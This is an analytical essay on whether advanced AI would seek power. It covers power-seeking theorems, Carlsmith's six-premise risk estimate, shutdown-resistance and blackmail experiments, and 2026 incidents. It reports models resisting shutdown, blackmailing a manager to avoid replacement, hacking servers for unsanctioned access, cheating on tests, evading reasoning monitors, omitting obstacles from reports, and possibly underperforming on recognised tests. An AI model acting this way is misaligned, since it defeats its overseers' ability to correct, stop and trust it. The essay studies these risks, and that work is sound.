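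### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues worked out mathematically when an agent's best action is to seek power. They assumed that the agent always acts optimally, so they didn't have to ask whether it would recognize its best action or take it.

Suppose a robot has two possible moves. One switches it off for good. The other keeps it running and lets it choose whether to stay in the kitchen, the garden or the garage from then on. Each of these four final states has a reward, and the robot acts to get the highest average reward in the long run. We don't know the rewards, but they are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

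Ties have zero probability, so one state has the highest reward, and each of the four states is equally likely to be that one. The robot should switch itself off only if being off has the highest reward, which has probability 1/4, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on led to 99 possible final states, it would be best with probability 99/100.

The theorem doesn't rely on random rewards. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 7, 4 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four states, and the off state gets the 10 in six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

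"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the highest reward the agent could get from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the reward for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, a robot that is off gets 0.5 on average. A robot that can pick the best of three rooms gets 0.75. Staying on therefore gives the robot more power in this sense, even if it never uses that power against anyone.

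In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost ends the game in a single final state, while avoiding the ghost leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are very different from the game's real scoring system.

The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If only the next reward counts, the three rooms further on make no difference. The robot compares being off with the state it would otherwise enter next, and each is equally likely to be better.

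### What the theorem leaves out

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only optimal behaviour in environments with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their environment. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting can redirect the agent towards different outcomes.

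A bigger gap is that developers don't choose rewards at random. Six of the 24 arrangements make switching off the best move, and a developer who wants that result needs only one of them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. We can learn little about what designers will build from a theorem that assumes almost nothing about them. Turner and colleagues reply that good rewards may be hard to specify. That is plausible, because people easily leave something important out of the goals they write down, but it is a separate argument from the theorem.

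The goal a system learns may also differ from the reward used in training. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to allow for this in 2023. They assumed that training settles how an agent behaves in situations it has met, and that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function consistent with that behaviour. For each such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, there is another with the rewards for being off and for some other lasting state swapped. If the agent looks far enough ahead, this second function favours staying on. The more lasting states the agent can reach, the more such alternatives there are, and the less likely it is to choose shutdown.

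Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. The same assumption would imply that an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes has at best an even chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone. Modern systems learn what theft is and apply the idea to animals they have never encountered. They do this imperfectly, so a system could still respond badly to shutdown requests if its training included few of them. Whether it would depends on how that particular system was trained, which we can't learn by counting reward functions.

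An agent could stay switched on without taking control of anything. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say nobody yet understands formally when this would happen.

### Choices that lead to more choices

Gallow also assumed that we don't know what an AI's goals will be, but he reached a less alarming conclusion. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one brings her resources.

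This doesn't contradict the 3/4 in the robot example, because the robot can choose again after its first move. Gallow found the same effect in a game where Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. She will almost certainly wait on the first day, because taking the first prize makes sense only if she prefers it to every later one.

He also found that Sia tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose later between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. That gives three possible results: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with her new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Third, he found that she has a mild tendency to prefer acts that leave less to chance.

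Gallow argues that none of these tendencies amounts to a tendency to survive or gather resources. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably play the first round. He also warns that an act can be more likely than each of the alternatives and still be unlikely. A person asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

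Gallow's single-choice examples are an unfair test of resource-seeking, because people mostly want resources to use in later choices. His examples with several choices are more relevant, and there the theory predicts something close to what Bostrom expected. The roulette example is also unusual, since safety rarely means having nothing left to decide. Still, Gallow is right that the answer depends on which decisions an agent faces and what it wants, and that intelligence alone determines neither.

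### Tasks with an end

Many tasks give an agent little reason to gather power. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. An agent whose only task is to buy a ticket to Vienna has nothing to gain from staying switched on after buying it. Most of the work people give to agents today is bounded like this.

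A bounded task can still be unsafe. Bostrom later argued in *Superintelligence* that an agent can always try to become slightly more certain that it has succeeded. If it is 99.9% sure that the ticket is valid and has no other goal, it has a reason to spend any amount of other people's money to reach 99.99%. A limit on time and spending would remove most of that reason, as long as the agent treats the limit as part of its goal or software enforces it.

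Bounded tasks can also be impossible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face each only had to retrieve one piece of data, but they couldn't find an honest way to do it and didn't give up. A narrow goal doesn't limit how much power is useful to an agent unless the agent can achieve the goal or is willing to stop trying.

### Machines without a survival instinct

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks the worry rests on a mistaken comparison with animals. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those urges, and that machines, which didn't evolve, would have them only if somebody built them in.

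This is a good answer to people who expect a machine to fear death, but not to Bostrom, who accepted that an AI system may place no value on its own survival. He claimed that the system would still have a reason to stay on while it had something left to do. LeCun gave a better reply to this argument in a public debate the same year, saying that engineers capable of building such a machine wouldn't be foolish enough to give it a simple goal with no safeguards. That reply depends on how engineers behave in practice, and the record of unsanctioned actions in 2026 shows that skilled engineers sometimes leave out important safeguards.

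Bostrom considered keeping the same goal more fundamental than survival for software, because a program can be copied or moved to another machine. He listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose an agent's goal is to book flights. It would be irrational for the agent to neglect the bookings while it has that goal, but once it gives up the goal, it has no reason to make them. So the agent can give up the goal without ever failing to act on a goal it still has.

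The obvious reply is that the agent makes the decision while it still has the old goal. If it chooses whatever will get the most flights booked, it will reject a change that leads to fewer bookings. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one reader suspected that the whole dispute was about the word "goal". The reader worried about agents that care about something as firmly as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Such an agent would resist a change of goal whatever philosophers decide about rationality. The timing argument also doesn't apply to resources, which help with a goal only while the agent has it.

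### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad argues that even if many AI agents would seek some power, this falls far short of what the most serious warnings require, including Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world. For the warnings to hold, AI agents would have to seek so much power that people would permanently lose control if the agents succeeded.

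A common reason to expect AI agents to seek power is that they will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't need to overthrow anyone. To seek extreme power, a system would have to care far too little about what happened to people, or care so much about something else that their interests hardly counted.

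Thorstad doubts that training would go that badly wrong. Stuart Russell imagined a system that, when asked to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He thinks many theorists imagine a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but unable to see why it shouldn't.

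The orthogonality thesis directly challenges this argument, because an agent could understand the moral reasons perfectly and not act on them. GPT-4o's refusal is also weak evidence, since the model was answering a question rather than doing a job. Other models have cheated on coding tests after being explicitly told not to. But cheating on a test is much less serious than infecting people with cancer, and systems that cheat may still reliably refuse to infect anyone. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that current failures would become that serious, but nobody has ruled it out either, and an agent could do enormous damage with far less power than ruling the world would take.

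### Tests of resistance to shutdown

Experiments can at least show whether today's models avoid being switched off. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known ones. According to Thorstad, they gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

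The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Their instructions had told them to solve the problems and hadn't asked them to accept shutdown, so the researchers tried adding that request:

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with it | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
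| Put it above every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that even these instructions were ambiguous. When they told three leading models that complying meant carrying on and requesting the next problem, the models stopped resisting shutdown. The models also stopped resisting when told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be erased.

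If the models had a survival instinct, they should have resisted more when they faced permanent deletion. They didn't, which is strong evidence against such an instinct. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is staying on as a means to an end, as Bostrom predicted. But he also predicted that this reason would usually decide what an agent does, and in these tests a clear request nearly always outweighed it.

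Thorstad is also cautious because nothing harmful was at stake in the maths problems, the study used only one kind of task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from a single model. But users often give unclear instructions, and even a low rate of resistance matters for a widely used product. Agents that ignored 2% of stop commands would ignore 200 a day if people sent 10,000. All the models named here date from 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them.

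### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" gave models a harmful way to avoid being replaced. In its main scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learns that a manager plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the manager cancelled the shutdown.

Models from other companies also turned to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Other scenarios tested whether models would leak company secrets or let someone die. In its account of the study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports that models from every major developer tested did something harmful in at least some cases, and that Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at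 the time.

The researchers changed the scenario to find out what caused the blackmail. Some models still resorted to it when they faced only replacement or only a conflict with the company's aims. When they faced neither, blackmail almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the models weren't just using whatever gossip they found. Instructions not to exploit personal information made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

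Critics object that the story was contrived. It gave the model a secret, a deadline and few ways to protect its goal other than blackmail, so the model may have been completing an obvious plot. Anthropic checked this by having Claude Opus 4 first consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the manager in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 7% of those where it concluded it was a test. If it had merely been playing along with a test, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was being tested. But a model's stated conclusion may not reflect what drove its behaviour, so this answers the objection only in part.

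The objection is right about frequency. The 96% rate comes from a fictional scenario written to leave the model few options, so it is almost no guide to how often a model would behave this way in ordinary office work.

The security tests of 2026 are better evidence on that point, because nobody designed them to provoke power-seeking. The Hugging Face breach supports the claim about resources, but it is much weaker evidence of self-preservation, which wasn't among the main motives investigators found. Alibaba's cryptocurrency-mining agent fits the theory less well than it seems, since it had no apparent use for the money.

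### Training agents not to mind being switched off

If an agent avoids shutdown because it prefers what happens when it stays on, designers could try to remove that preference. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that they would have little room for error. He considered agents that care about results and don't mind whether they interfere with an off switch to get them. Under several standard assumptions about rational choice, such an agent will try to stop people from pressing the switch if it expects better results from staying on, and will try to get it pressed if it expects better results from being off.

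Thorstad replies that a request can change what the agent prefers. His dog wants to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A shutdown request could similarly change the preferences of an agent that cares about people's wishes. The request would also be evidence that continuing might cause harm, which is the agent's reason to defer in the off-switch game. This reply works only for an agent that already cares about people to some degree, so it can't reassure someone who doubts that training will produce such agents.

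Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried a method that doesn't depend on the agent caring about people. They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid games. In some games, an agent could press a button to make the game longer. The training rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had and for choosing short and long games equally often. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. They did not tend to prolong their own existence, so they lacked one reason to resist being switched off.

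However, these agents often stop when carrying on would be better. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 99. An ordinary agent would always choose the long game and collect 99 coins, while one that chooses each game equally often would average 50. That loss may not matter for an agent that books flights, because the user decides when the job is over, but it would matter a great deal for one that runs a shop. If that agent had no preference between closing tomorrow and trading for another year, it might neglect to renew the lease.

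## From greater capability to lost control, premise by premise

An AI system with a reason to seek power will escape human control only if it is capable enough to get that power and people fail to stop it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the route from capable AI to catastrophe into six premises and estimates how likely each one is. Carlsmith worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He stressed that his estimates were unstable guesses, but they make it much easier to see where people disagree.

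### Six premises and their estimates

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, hacking, business strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it plans with a fairly accurate picture of what it could gain from power over people. His premises are that, by 2070:

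1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
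6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

Each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the chance that the whole argument holds. In 2023, the company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

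| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Much harder to make safe | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

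Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, but it ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought it twice as likely that people would have strong reasons to build these systems and find it much harder to make them safe. But they thought catastrophe was much less likely to follow. Given those premises, their figures imply a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's estimate of about 25%. They expected people to catch or contain the problem, so evidence about whether people can do this matters more to the dispute than further evidence that AI is becoming capable.

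### What AI systems can already do

METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, measures an AI agent's capability by its time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR bases task length on how long skilled people take, and most of its tasks are in software. The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours that spring, but considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

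An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that people can leave it alone for 12 hours. A stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon. Bengio and colleagues, who asked what agents could do reliably, put the horizon at about half an hour for some programming tasks in early 2026, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, unlike running a company or a political campaign.

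Hacking is closer to what Carlsmith had in mind, because it can turn skill directly into access. In December 2025, AISI reported that leading models were completing about half of its apprentice-level security tasks, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. By September 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model qualifies for that rating if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

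OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that AISI placed this model among the best at cyberattacks, while the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Even so, the first premise may already hold for cyberattacks. It's less clear that anyone has built an APS system in Carlsmith's sense, because a system can be very good at breaking into computers but poor at strategy or managing a long project.

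Carlsmith's second premise is easier to accept than it was in 2021. He mainly doubted it because collections of narrow programs might do the same work without planning. Developers have since put most of their effort into agents that plan. The incentive to build these systems can exist even if nobody wants the properties that make them dangerous. Carlsmith compares this to a world where people want tables but can only build flammable ones.

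If we treat the first two premises as certain and keep his other estimates unchanged, his total rises from about 5% to 10%. The superforecasters' total rises only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

### AI's part in building better AI

Faster AI research would make the first premise true sooner. It would also affect the later ones, because people would have less time to notice and fix problems. If AI progress doubled in pace and a government took two years to respond to a serious incident, the systems it then had to regulate would be ahead of those that caused the incident by what used to be four years of progress.

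The best outside evidence on this comes from one company, Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused this. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the team's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Taken literally, these estimates imply that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI's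 help.

People still directed the research and mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This could be an exaggeration, but it is compatible with a doubling overall, because if AI made just over half the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take half as long.

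The finding has serious weaknesses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration. Anthropic may also have improved quickly partly because it was catching up with OpenAI.

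I would be wrong to call the result a surprise only to outsiders, however: METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

 Mowshowitz writes that one well-known forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic has committed to stricter security and monitoring once progress reaches twice its best sustained pace from before AI helped much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it, though the reviewers agreed that the risk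 of catastrophe from those models was low.

Cotra also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and a one-year-old trend is a poor basis for forecasting a much more capable kind of system.

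OpenAI's own ratings support the same conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, this means roughly that the model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. The tests included finding out why real experiments at OpenAI had failed and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. These tasks are also well defined, so success on them is only weak evidence that a model can choose a good research question.

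### What developers can't yet guarantee

Carlsmith's third premise can hold even if safe AI is possible. A system with flawed goals can still be safe in practice if it never meets a situation in which those goals lead it to seek power. Developers can work on its goals, limit its capabilities or control its circumstances. Carlsmith gave the premise only a 40% probability because he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

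Some evidence supports that hope. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Developers can improve behaviour they can measure. But refusing to help with fraud is a different skill from respecting limits during a long task, and a model could improve at one without the other.

Carlsmith worried about behaviour that developers can't measure. If training penalises a system for lying, the system may learn to tell the truth, or only to avoid the lies that people detect. Both would produce the same test results. The difference would appear only when the system had a chance to lie undetected.

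*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) listed the ability of some systems to tell training from use as a precondition for this danger. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. In some tests, it was also better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning, and it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work.

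None of this shows that the model has a hidden goal. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, though a similar score means less if the model recognises more of the tests. Mowshowitz suspects that it recognised some biology tests as tests and did worse on them as a result, whether or not it consciously chose to. This is speculative, since outside evaluators also disagreed about its biology skills, and poor tests could explain the conflicting results. One evaluator found large improvements, while another found both gains and losses.

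### How capability can weaken oversight

The *International AI Safety Report* gives three conditions for the same danger. A system must have the capability to escape control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Carlsmith's first premise is about capability, and his third is mostly about propensity. His fourth and fifth depend heavily on the environment, including how well people respond.

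The three conditions are more useful for preventing a particular accident, because removing any one of them is enough. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents had the skill and the tendency to break in, and weak isolation gave them the opportunity. They had no lasting way to keep running after OpenAI stopped the test. Carlsmith's premises are better for forecasting, because they include the incentives that lead people to create those conditions.

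These conditions can interact, since greater capability can also worsen the environment by weakening oversight. The simplest reason is that agents can work faster than people can review what they do. Agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before anyone at OpenAI understood the July attack. At 30 seconds each, one person would need nearly 15 working weeks to read them all.

Scale makes this worse. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 changes to its software each day and its staff can properly check 100. If one change is harmful and the staff choose at random, they have a 1% chance of checking it. They can do better by concentrating on suspicious changes, but only if the harmful one looks suspicious.

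Some work is also too hard for people to check, even when they have time. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes this kind of danger in its own research. A model could alter test results, introduce weaknesses into research software or give a misleading account of an experiment. The work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but researchers would then rely on it to build and test later models.

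One remedy is to have AI do the checking. Axios reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training. This helps with speed and scale but less with trust, because people then have to know whether the supervising models are reliable. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ways to verify such oversight among their research priorities, which suggests that nobody has a satisfactory method yet.

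### Warning shots and correction

Carlsmith expected problems to appear first in weaker systems, where people could correct them. In 2021, he listed warning shots that should cause alarm: AI agents lying to people, breaking out of closed environments, getting resources without permission and manipulating how people score them. Agents did or attempted all of these in the security tests of 2026. Companies lost some data, servers and staff time in the breaches, but the damage fell far short of the trillion dollars in his fourth premise, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

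Many people expect such failures to prompt correction well before the damage gets that large. This is one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting the fourth premise. Accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and most countries have avoided human cloning even though scientists could probably have pursued it. Companies also have good reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. A frightening enough failure might also make people accept a ban they would never have considered before.

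He gives three reasons why warnings might not be enough. First, noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick fix may remove the visible behaviour without changing what caused it. Second, more capable systems may give fewer warnings because they are better at predicting what people will detect, so a period without warnings could mean that developers have solved the problem or that they can no longer see it. Third, the least cautious developers may carry on and pressure the rest. Scientists agreed on the basics of climate change in the 1980s, but emissions kept rising for decades.

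The response to the 2026 incidents gives some support to both sides. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and strengthened its containment of agents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. About four months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI released a more capable model that was harder to monitor in some tests. So people have corrected specific weaknesses quickly, which is more than the pessimists would expect from their climate comparison. But they haven't shown that they can hold back a more capable model until they can monitor it as well as the last one.

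### From great damage to disempowerment

Causing a trillion dollars of damage is much easier than taking power from everyone and keeping it. Carlsmith lists what a system might use to take power, including stolen money, extra computing power, human labour, political influence and automated weapons. He also lists what could stop it: a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars, experiments take time, and a system that outperforms any single person may still lose to a well-equipped organisation.

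People could lose control even if no single system took over. Chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them, even though no one person rules the world. Carlsmith argues that people could end up in a similar position if most of the leading systems sought power in unintended ways and also ran most of science and the economy. The systems wouldn't need a common plan and might compete fiercely with one another.

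The sixth premise is partly a question of values, which is why Carlsmith gave the superforecasters' 40% less weight. Someone could think AI systems would build a good future even if they took power without permission, perhaps because they were conscious and happy, or because intelligent beings tend to arrive at similar values. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone leads to good values. For example, a program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it gets smarter. He accepts that people may one day choose to share power with AI systems, but objects to the systems forcing that choice on them. Readers who don't want to settle this question can stop at the fifth premise, where the totals are 5.4% and 0.5%.

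### Whether intelligence brings power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the assumption behind much of this argument that greater intelligence automatically brings power. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they define power as the ability to change one's environment and argue that people get most of theirs from technology and institutions. In their view, people decide how much power to give an AI system and can use better tools to increase their own.

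Carlsmith concedes part of this. He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. People can also shape AI systems as they build them, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people too often overlook the many options between watching a program's every action and giving up oversight. Engineers can, for example, give a program only the access it needs, monitor it for unusual behaviour and add circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to reward such care. In self-driving cars, Waymo has grown while Cruise, with a worse safety record, has closed its robotaxi business.

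The security tests of 2026 count against the claim that people decide how much power a system gets. OpenAI's agents got administrator access to Hugging Face's servers by hacking, which lets a capable system gain access that nobody granted it. The market also has less influence over experiments inside a laboratory, where no customer is choosing between careful and careless products. But Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary engineering would have prevented most of the damage, and that OpenAI could still switch its agents off. Their view is most convincing where an operator knows what a system needs to do and can block everything else, and less convincing for an AI that does research, because it needs wide access and few people can check its work.

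They may also be right that AI will change most of the economy slowly. Slow change would limit how much infrastructure a misaligned system could reach in the next few years, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the laboratories, because Anthropic can use a new model in its own research months before anyone else has it.

### Whether defenders can keep up

The same capabilities that help a rogue agent attack can help people defend themselves. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. If defenders find and fix these flaws first, attackers have fewer to use. OpenAI gives a small group of approved users access to cyber capabilities that it withholds from the public, which should give defenders a head start. A rogue system would also face many AI systems working for its opponents.

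After someone finds a flaw, though, someone still has to write a repair, test it and persuade thousands of organisations to install it. A hospital with one part-time technician will probably be among the last to do so, and an attacker needs only one target that hasn't been updated.

Defence by AI also assumes that the defenders' systems are trustworthy. This is reasonable if one model was badly trained and the others are sound. But if developers use similar training methods and those methods are flawed, the defending systems could share the same weakness. Safety filters can also hinder defenders, as when those on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's staff from analysing the attack.

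### Whether multiplying premises makes the risk look too small

People are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so an argument with enough steps always looks unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this common mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. At 80% each, six premises have a combined probability of 26% and ten have 11%, even if each one seems quite safe. People may also forget to judge each premise as if the earlier ones were true. If power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, the usual defences would have failed badly, so disempowerment should look more likely in that world than it does today.

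The superforecasters' answers fit this criticism. When asked directly, they put the chance that all six premises were true at 1%, five times the 0.2% found by multiplying their median answers to the separate premises. Some of that gap may arise because multiplying medians can give a different result from multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median.

Carlsmith tested his numbers by cutting the argument to three premises. He put the probability that the systems are possible at 65%, that safe ones are much harder to build at 35%, and that the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe at 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He admits that this is weak evidence, since he already had the longer version in mind. In an online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he also said that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong.

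Carlsmith's total could be too low because it leaves out routes to catastrophe that don't require all of his premises to be true. For example, a careless group might release a dangerous system that nobody else found attractive. The total could also be too high, since Carlsmith notes that detailed stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and that most of the people he discusses AI with already worry about it.

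If the risk of catastrophe were 1% a year and stayed there, the chance of avoiding one from 2026 to 2070 would be only about 64%. People would have to get the yearly risk close to zero, and surviving the first few years wouldn't show that they had.

### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue for a much higher risk in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

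The argument starts from the fact that developers train AI systems without designing each part, so nobody chooses exactly what a system ends up pursuing. Evolution favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but people today enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, training that rewards helpful behaviour could produce a system that pursues something only loosely related to helping people. A superintelligence could then further its goals by using the world's resources for itself, and people couldn't stop it.

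Their main disagreement with Carlsmith is about whether mistakes can be corrected. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse because they survive it, but nobody would get a second attempt if the first system able to overpower humanity had the wrong goals. Developers would have to rely on methods they had tested only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. Evidence that models increasingly recognise tests strengthens this worry, because good behaviour in a test is then a less reliable guide to behaviour when the stakes are real.

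The strength of this argument depends on how large the jump in capability is between the last system people can correct and the first one they can't. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the one before, developers can use well-understood systems to monitor the next, and most of what they have learned should carry over. A rapid acceleration of AI research would make the jump larger. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think that people won't keep control by default. But they don't show that losing control is nearly certain, because training, monitoring, rival systems and political restraint would all have to fail, and they don't rule out every one of these.

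### How widely experts disagree

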